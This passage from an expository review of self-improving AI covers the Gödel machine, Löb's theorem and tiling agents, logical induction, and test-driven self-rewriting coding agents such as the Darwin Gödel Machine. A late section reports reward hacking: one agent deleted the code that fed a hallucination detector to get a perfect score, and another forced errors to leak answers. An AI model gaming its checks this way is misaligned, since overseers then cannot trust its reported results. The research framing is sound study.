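- the costs of computing and the rewards, for example that a certain input adds 3 to the total
- the environment, or at least a set of possible environments
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the initial software itself
- the utility function.

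Software can contain a full description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is no more circular than a program that prints its own text, and such programs exist.

The searcher tests short programs, called *proof techniques*, that generate proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains, so it cannot add an invalid step. Recording the memory's contents is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

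The search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*, which has this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(keep searching at time t₁)

The theorem includes a time, t₁, because checking the theorem also takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine changes a single bit from 0 to 1 and hands control to the new program, which can overwrite all the old software.

### An example

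Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 hours and earns one point for every file it sorts. Its solver could sort 10 files an hour, but the scheduler gives half the computing time to the proof searcher, so the machine sorts 5.

At hour 200 the searcher reaches a rewrite that doubles the solver's speed and deletes the searcher. After two hours of installation, the solver would work full time at 20 files an hour. Suppose the searcher can reach only one other rewrite, which triples the solver's speed, also deletes the searcher, and takes two hours to install. Until the searcher finds it, the machine continues to sort 5 files an hour.

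| Choice at hour 200 | Files sorted from then on |
|---|---|
| Switch to the doubling rewrite | 798 × 20 = 15,960 |
| Keep searching, and find the tripling rewrite at hour 500 | 300 × 5 + 498 × 30 = 16,440 |
| Keep searching, and find the tripling rewrite at hour 600 | 400 × 5 + 398 × 30 = 13,940 |

If the search would find the tripling rewrite at hour 500, the target theorem for the doubling rewrite is false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching. If the search would find the tripling rewrite only at hour 600, the theorem is true. A machine that proves it will switch and never get the faster program.

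To find that proof, the machine has to show that its future search will not find the tripling rewrite before about hour 519. It doesn't need to calculate the exact utilities, only to show which is higher. The proof is easier for a rewrite that leaves the searcher in place, because the machine then gives up few later discoveries. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If much of its lifetime remains, the machine can probably show that the speedup is worth the moment the rewrite takes.

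The search also takes time away from sorting. A machine with no searcher would sort 10,000 files in its 1,000 hours. The machine that switches at hour 200 sorts 1,000 files before the switch and 15,960 after it, for a total of 16,960. If it had found the same proof only at hour 800, it would have sorted 4,000 files before the switch and 3,960 after it, for a total of 7,960, which is fewer than if it had never searched. Switching at hour 800 would still be the right decision if nothing better were coming, because the target theorem compares only what can happen from that moment on.

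### The optimality theorem

The *global optimality theorem* assumes that the utility function is formally defined and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. It states that whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running the new program now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

The short proof compares the machine's two options at time t₁, which are to switch or to keep searching. The utility of searching already accounts for every rewrite that the searcher might find later, possibly infinitely many, and the time needed to find them. By the target theorem, switching has higher utility than searching. If waiting for a later rewrite had higher utility, the machine could not have proved the target theorem.

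Schmidhuber says the machine therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum, where a small improvement blocks the way to a larger one. A globally optimal rewrite need not produce the best possible program, or even the best one the searcher would eventually have found. In the example, the machine is right to take the doubling rewrite when the tripling one is 400 hours away.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, in which the machine may make any change it can prove will do no harm. The theorem then guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

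One objection is that the target theorem seems to cover only a single switch, after which the new program might damage itself. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, replies that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes it leads to. He is right about what the target theorem states, since utility covers the rest of the machine's life. But if the new program will itself make changes based on proofs, the old program must also prove enough to justify relying on those proofs, which leads to the Löbian obstacle discussed in the next section.

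### What the guarantee is relative to

The theorem requires consistent axioms, but consistent axioms can be false. Suppose one axiom states that pressing a lever gives a reward of 3 when the reward is really 0. Until the machine presses the lever, this axiom contradicts nothing, and the machine may prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever for the rest of its life. That rewrite would be optimal if the axioms were true, but it is useless because pressing the lever earns no reward.

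Once the machine presses the lever and records the result, it has a contradiction, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including every target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that axioms about probabilities avoid some of this trouble, because an unlikely observation does not contradict them. The probabilities they state can still be wrong.

The guarantee is also relative to the utility function. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not replace this function with a bogus one that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function. This requirement protects whatever goal the designer chose, good or bad. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once someone publishes a practical self-improving machine, many users will give it goals that conflict at least partly with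 those of humans.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the kind the machine uses, if it includes arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The usefulness of a particular rewrite may be one of them, and the machine will then never make that rewrite, however much computing time it has. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove any target theorem. A machine with limited time and memory also misses every rewrite whose proof is too long for it to find.

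Some critics cite Rice's theorem against the Gödel machine. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events. His reply seems right, since the machine needs a proof about one particular rewrite, not a procedure that works for all rewrites.

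His more general reply is weaker. If no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, he says, then humans "cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved to be useful, as Claude does in Anthropic's speed-up test. Similarly, Schmidhuber's own earlier *success-story algorithm* let a learning program modify itself, measured the rewards that followed, and undid modifications that had not led to faster gains. He regards this method as theoretically much less powerful than the Gödel machine, but learners built this way solved a complex task without proving anything about their modifications.

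A better defence is that a Gödel machine can also run tests. Its utility is an expected value, so it only has to prove that a rewrite can be expected to increase utility, given what it has observed. It can also prove that an experiment is worth running, then rewrite its solver to run it.

Proving that a rewrite is worthwhile requires axioms that connect test results with later rewards, and the designer has to decide how much to assume. Stronger assumptions allow shorter proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a solver that needs a very long set-up phase, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. A weaker assumption, such as that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, is more likely to be true but supports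 fewer proofs. For a machine that trains language models, someone would have to state formally how a change in the training code affects the finished model, or at least how likely each effect is. Engineers now learn this mostly by training models and measuring them.

### The cost of the search

Schmidhuber's search method for the machine gives each proof technique w a probability P(w) that falls with its length. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of n instructions gets probability 1/Kⁿ. The search runs in phases. The time budget doubles with each phase, and every technique gets a share proportional to its probability.

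If some technique w, unknown in advance, would produce the required proof in f steps, the search finds a proof within a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps. As proofs get harder, the search time therefore grows no faster than w's own running time, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity.

That factor can be enormous. In a language with 10 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. If it takes 1,000 steps to run, finding it may take around 10²³ steps. At a trillion steps a second, that is more than 3,000 years, and each additional instruction multiplies the time by ten.

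Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter because they can never remove their constant slowdowns, which are typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can remove a slowdown from its own searcher if it can prove that doing so is useful, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first such proof. In the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he acknowledges that the slowdown may matter until the first rewrite.

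One remedy is to give the machine useful theorems as extra axioms, so that it does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends his paper with the practical question of which theorems to add. He responds to the objection that automated theorem provers need human help by arguing that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already depend heavily on automated search, and that humans also find hard proofs hard. Better provers would reduce the computation needed for the search, but they would not correct a false model of the environment.

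### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementation in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), but in an interview with Muehlhauser two years later, Steunebrink still described an actual implementation as ongoing work.

He considered one technical problem solved: how a program can inspect and modify itself at any moment while it runs. His programming system, Sleight, divides a computation into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them. On an average desktop computer, this gives about 50 million opportunities a second.

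He was still working on how to encode Sleight's operating rules inside a program that Sleight runs. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are commonly designed for facts that stay fixed during a proof, but here the facts include the prover's own changing memory. Schmidhuber's design handles part of this problem by not recording any piece of memory that would change while the machine reads it.

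Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine, sit back and wait for the singularity. He expected people would have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, testing and correcting it much as they do children. The later Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, uses tests instead of proofs.

### A guarantee without a rate

The optimality theorem covers every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem, but it does not guarantee that the machine will make any. A machine whose axioms are too weak to prove anything useful satisfies the theorem by running its original software for its whole lifetime. A rewrite can also bring only a tiny saving, as long as that saving outweighs the loss from switching. The first proof may also come too late for the savings to make up for the time spent searching, as it did at hour 800 in the example.

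A Gödel machine that rewrites itself once may not do so again. Schmidhuber describes a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware, which could help it find further improvements. He also describes environments where the best policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible. In these, the machine may delete its proof searcher, which raises its utility but ends its self-improvement. A target theorem requires only that the new program earn more reward, while Good's argument depends on machines that keep getting better at design.

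Schmidhuber has nevertheless been optimistic about the pace. In the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from around 2011, he was asked how likely it is that an AI at or below human level will modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. He answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there", and listed the Gödel machine first. In his reply to Chalmers, *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), he argued that progress towards self-improving AI was already well beyond what many philosophers and futurists knew.

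The mathematics was real progress, but it cannot be used to forecast how long self-improvement would take. Such a forecast would require knowing how long a real computer with realistic axioms takes to find its first useful proofs, and how much each rewrite shortens the search for the next. Schmidhuber's bound on search time cannot be used to calculate the first of these without a value for 1/P(w), which depends on a proof technique that nobody has yet found.

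## Whether a system can prove that its successor is trustworthy

A Gödel machine that switches to another proof-based program needs some assurance that the new program's proofs will have true conclusions. Löb's theorem (1955) limits how much of this assurance a proof system can give about itself.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so T can prove theorems about what T proves. Write □P for "T proves P". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts □P → P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem describes when T can prove this:

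If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. For example, let P be 0 = 1. If T is consistent, it cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. Since 0 = 1 is false, that statement amounts to "T is consistent", so this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

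1. If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can reproduce the steps of checking the proof.
2. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), so provable statements combine in the usual way.
3. T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. The method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", written □L → P.

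Now assume that T proves □P → P, and reason inside T. Suppose L is provable. Then □L is provable, by the third fact. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, □L → P is also provable. By the second fact, P is provable, so P holds by the assumption. This derives P from □L, so T proves □L → P. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T proves □L, so T proves P.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science use these logics. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

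### The obstacle

Suppose an agent controls a boiler valve with ten settings. It chooses a setting only when T proves that the setting is safe. The agent wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. It knows that if the successor chooses setting n, then T proves n is safe. To approve the successor, it must get from there to the conclusion that n really is safe, so it needs this statement for every n:

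□(n is safe) → n is safe

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if the successor proves in T that this setting is safe, then it is safe" only for settings that T already proves safe. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose settings 1 to 6 are safe and 7 to 10 are dangerous. The agent can prove that the first six are safe. It can also prove that setting 9 is dangerous, but it cannot rule out that the successor will prove it safe, because ruling that out would amount to proving T consistent. If T did prove the statement for all ten settings, it would also prove that all ten are safe, which contradicts its proof that setting 9 is dangerous.

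With ten settings, the agent could build a successor that uses only the first six. This stops working when the successor will meet more situations than the agent can examine or find solutions the agent cannot foresee, which are the main reasons for building a more capable successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor under that restriction. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list it, along with decision theory, among four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

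*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to having to approve in advance every judgment the successor might make, which is harder than approving a single judgment. Some rewrites don't require this general approval. A Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher, as in the file-sorting example, only has to verify one fixed program.

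Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length. This limit does not by itself remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents with bounded resources (Critch, 2016).

### The descending chain

An obvious repair is to add the missing statement as an axiom. Call the original system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true". An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. It still cannot approve one that uses T₁, because the new axiom covers only proofs in T₀. A designer can add the same kind of axiom for T₁ to get T₂, and so on. An axiom that covered every proof in its own system, including proofs that use the axiom, would make the system inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

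So each agent can approve only successors with a strictly weaker system. If the designer regards T₀ as the weakest acceptable system, an agent with T₃ can start a chain of three hand-overs, to T₂, T₁ and T₀. The last agent can still act, but it cannot approve another agent that reasons as it does. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand hand-overs.

The lost strength would hardly affect most of the agents' work, since tasks such as calculating the pressure in a boiler do not require T₁₀₀₀. It would affect the approval of successors, which self-improvement depends on. A line of agents could get faster at every hand-over and still reach an agent that could not approve a successor.

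### Constructions that keep their strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent would not choose to change it in itself or its successors, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes the paper's two constructions of an endless sequence of agents, in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

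One way to get such a sequence is Benya Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*. In a simplified form, the proof system has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, and an extra rule: if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose the boiler agent wants to prove that the pressure will stay safe for the next κ seconds. It controls the valve for one second, then hands over to a successor that acts only on a proof that the pressure will stay safe for κ seconds from the hand-over. The rule lets the first agent conclude that the pressure will stay safe for κ − 1 of those seconds. Adding the second during which it controls the valve gives κ. Both agents use the same system.

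The rule is sound if the system's other axioms are true. When κ is 0 the rule never applies, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the rule correct for κ = 1, so everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1, and so on for every whole number.

The countdown suits goals that require nothing to go wrong for a certain time, but it is a drawback when the goal is to get a button pressed within κ seconds. The agent cannot exclude the possibility that κ is 0, in which case the rule provides no information about the successor. The agent therefore has to press the button itself and cannot leave the job for later.

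Removing the countdown leads to the *procrastination paradox*, in which every agent fully trusts the next one's proofs and acts only on a proof that someone will press the button. The first agent leaves the button alone because its successor will act only on a proof that someone will press it. Every later agent reasons the same way. Each has a proof that someone will press the button, but nobody ever does, so the system that let the agents escape the Löbian obstacle proves falsehoods.

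*Paradoxes of rational agency* also mentions a more modest option, which is to restrict which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. If people verify the proof checker once and the machine can never alter it, the machine does not have to approve a new one. The checker then cannot improve, although the rest of the machine can.

### Replacing certainty with probability

A related limit is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a "loophole" in this theorem. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found it by replacing truth with probability.

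Their system assigns a probability 𝐏 to every sentence, including sentences about 𝐏. If 𝐏(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. One sentence, G, is equivalent to "𝐏(G) is below 0.5". If 𝐏(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which makes 𝐏(G) equal to 1. If 𝐏(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, which makes 𝐏(G) equal to 0. So 𝐏(G) must be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that 𝐏(G) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it cannot be certain that 𝐏(G) is exactly 0.5, because it would then be certain that G is false.

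The loss of accuracy is therefore tiny, but computation is a much bigger obstacle. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no practical way to calculate it, and Demski and colleagues describe the system as computationally infeasible.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others, gives an algorithm for a *logical inductor*, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it reasons. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and they must not allow any trader with limited computing power to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

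One of the paper's theorems concerns self-trust. Roughly speaking, given that a logical inductor will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it assigns that statement a probability of at least 95%, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. The statement "my future probability for this statement will be below 0.5" shows the limits of this trust. Given that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns the statement a very low probability, which is right because the statement is then false. Given that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the theorem avoids paradox by giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

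Logical inductors improve on the proof-based agents because they can trust conclusions that they cannot yet reach. But the theorem applies in the long run and doesn't specify when the trust becomes reliable. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so a successor with a new design would need a separate argument.

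### Later work on tiling

Demski and colleagues return to tiling with agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proofs. They cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and add a positive result, which Armstrong did not provide. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity.

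Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face. The main theorem is that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof uses the fact that a self-modification fixes in advance what the agent will do in some later situation. The agent would choose the best action in that situation anyway, so it gains nothing by fixing the choice now.

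The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which excludes failures of coordination between an agent's own choices. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red twice and miss the $10. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to exclude such cases.

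Another assumption is that each self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and cannot lead to further self-modifications. A third is that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, relaxes this assumption. If the agent's estimate can be wrong by ε, a self-modification can look better by at most ε. According to the notes, this does not guarantee tiling unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

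The model also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement, which is to become faster or better at reasoning. Its agents can only change what they will do. The theorem is therefore about whether an agent would keep its goals and safeguards when it could remove them, not about how capable a line of successors might become. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and think that tiling theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

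### Systems that do not demand proofs

Engineers adopt new neural networks on the basis of tests, and the networks themselves are not built to act only on proofs. Löb's theorem restricts what a proof system can prove about itself, so it does not rule out a model helping to build a better one, or show that such improvements must run out. A descending chain would appear only if each system were required to prove that the next is generally reliable.

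*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proofs would make an agent safer. It argues that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. It also argues that an agent proving something about the world must assume some probabilities, such as how reliable its memory is. Since those assumptions are arbitrary, the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Only proofs in pure mathematics avoid this problem. The argument is sound, and the Gödel machine has the same weakness when its axioms are false.

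Researchers who work on the obstacle mostly concede that real agents will not run on proofs. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but used them as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor. They wanted to isolate the question of what could justify trust in a system whose decisions nobody can predict. That question remains when test results replace proofs, because a successor can pass every test and then meet situations that the tests did not include.

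Another argument for proofs is that small risks add up over many changes. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of silently corrupting a system's goals. After a million changes, the chance that the goals are still intact is about 37%, and few tests could show that the risk per change is even that low. This calculation assumes that nobody notices or repairs the damage. If people can inspect each version and restore an old one, they can tolerate a much higher error rate.

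*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated *gate* can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, whether it uses tests or proofs. A gate is a procedure that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. For any gate, the paper constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate random or hiding its code does not remove this limit. A gate that accepts only proven improvements never accepts a bad successor, but it rejects infinitely many good ones.

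These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues state that self-improvement can still occur. Guarantees are possible if the gate runs a finite number of candidates under a time limit, but they cover only the score under that limit. In the paper's example, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was slow but correct. The score rises each time, so the gate is right by its own standard to accept the update. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program solves correctly at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5.

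Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence to illustrate a point, so it is not evidence of how often real systems deteriorate in this way. It does support the proponents' claim that the question of trust remains even when proof is no longer required. In this case, the loss is easy to detect with an occasional test that has a longer time limit. A loss that no practical test could expose would be harder to deal with. The theorems leave open whether people could catch such a loss, because they cover only fully automated procedures, and a gate that consults a person is not fully automated.

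## Agents that rewrite their own code and are tested

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but relies on tests instead of proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests should help a coding agent, but it may confuse the model using it. Their system therefore makes the change and measures the result on a coding benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic checks.

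The program is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, also called a *scaffold*. The language model inside the harness never changes.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an *archive* of agents, which at first contains only one. This starting agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files, creates them or overwrites them whole. Each iteration has five steps:

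1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working "children".
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then a larger set if it passes. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in all.
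5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards it otherwise.

An agent's chance of being selected as a parent is proportional to s/(1 + n), where n is its number of working children and s rises steeply with its score. At a score of 50%, s is 0.5, while at 20% it is about 0.05. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine working children has about the same chance as one that solves 20% and has none. Weak agents stay available because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

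Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. One agent changed its editing command so that, instead of overwriting a whole file, it replaced a particular piece of text, provided the text occurred exactly once. Later agents made several attempts at each task and asked a model to choose the best.

### Scores with parts of the system removed

SWE-bench tasks are problems from real Python projects and may require changes to several files. Polyglot tasks mostly require a solution in one file, in languages such as C++, Rust and Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rewrote the agents' code in both experiments. It also powered the agents during the SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini powered them on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 80 iterations and compared it with versions that each lacked one part.

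| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursion. In that version, the starting agent wrote every change, so improved agents made no further improvements. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the full system's improvement therefore required only the unchanged starting agent, repeated trials and an archive.

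The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that better agents make better changes. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap is probably not due to chance. But Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system. Both versions also ran for the same number of iterations, but by their estimate the full system's SWE-bench run cost $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed rewriter.

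A second measurement is closer to what recursion requires. In the full system, where improved agents rewrote their own code, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the rewriting.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent's benchmark score reflects its ability to improve itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at the Saudi university KAUST introduced in 2025, instead evaluates an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how this machine combines the clade's test results into a measure called *clade-level metaproductivity*.

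Suppose agent A solves 40 of 100 tasks, but its descendants solve only 60 of 200. Agent B solves 30 of 100, and its descendants solve 90 of 200. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin machine favours A, while the Huxley machine favours B because B and its descendants together solve 40% of their tasks, compared with 33% for A and its descendants.

The machine draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random and expands the clade with the highest draw. If a clade has few results, its draws vary widely, so it sometimes wins and gets more tests even when another clade has a better record.

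The paper that introduced the machine proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true metaproductivity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. No real system has this information, because an agent's true metaproductivity depends on descendants that do not exist yet. The machine instead estimates it from the descendants built so far.

### Changing the scaffold but not the model

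The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot rewrite its rules for choosing parent agents, its instructions for proposing improvements or its benchmark. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it by putting the task-solving code and the procedure for making new agents into one program that the agent can edit. An agent can then improve how it looks for improvements, which the earlier system could do only indirectly, by becoming a better programmer. Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also changes its evaluators as the agents change. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) nevertheless conclude that most self-improvement loops soon level off and that even the most sophisticated depend on outside benchmarks.

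A recent system from the company Poetiq automatically builds a harness for coding. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog review of the field, reports that the harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro from 78.6% to 90.9%. The same harness, unchanged, then scored 93.9% with GPT 5.5. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a harness can remain useful with a different model.

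The Darwin machine's results are mixed on whether improvements carry over between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. Switching to this better model had not helped the starting agent. On Polyglot, however, the best agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present these figures too as evidence that the improvements carry over, but gains of just over one point are weak support.

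A harness can remove obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, but those obstacles may run out. HarnessX, another 2026 system, improved most where the original agent was weakest, as one would expect if a strong model already works around many of these obstacles. SIA can change both the harness and the model's weights. On a Chinese legal task, it reached about 50% by changing the harness alone and 70% by also training the weights. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that both projects measured their gains on the same tasks they had optimised for.

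AlphaEvolve can affect language models by a different route, through the code used to train them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores the new programs, and the system stores the best correct ones in a database from which it draws its next starting points. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and *kernels* for matrix multiplication among its applications. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, and training a language model involves huge numbers of matrix multiplications.

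A faster kernel can therefore shorten the training of the next model that AlphaEvolve runs on. If the kernel takes up 10% of the training time and AlphaEvolve cuts the kernel's running time by a quarter, training takes 2.5% less time.

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, training code improved without any recursion. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one measure of performance improves. The agent kept 20 of about 700 edits, and together those 20 cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%. They also helped a model with twice as many layers. But the small model never replaced the agent, so the agent did not get better at finding edits.

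### Higher scores without the intended ability

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and a result, such as a list of passed tests, without using the tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert markers whenever it ran a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the tool use.

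After 150 iterations, the best agent had a perfect score of 2.0. Against its instructions, it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Another agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault itself. Selecting only by score would have favoured the agent that deleted the marker code. The detection code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

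An agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge, a 2026 benchmark, had to build a program to solve a set of tasks. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it built one designed to fail so that the error messages revealed the answers. The review also reports that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. If that holds generally, an evaluator that works for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next.

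Scores can also rise by chance. Suppose 80 equally good agents each have a 20% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 50 tasks. The highest score will be about 35% on average, so a graph of the best score so far would climb from around 20% to around 35%.

Chance alone cannot explain a rise to 50% on SWE-bench, where the leading agents attempted 200 tasks, but it may explain part of the rise on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%). The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the others was probably smaller still. Some of the difference between the two gains may also come from changes that specifically suited the 50 tasks.

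The best evidence of a real gain comes from tasks that were not used to select the agents. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller improvement over the starting agent's 20.0%.

### An error budget instead of a proof

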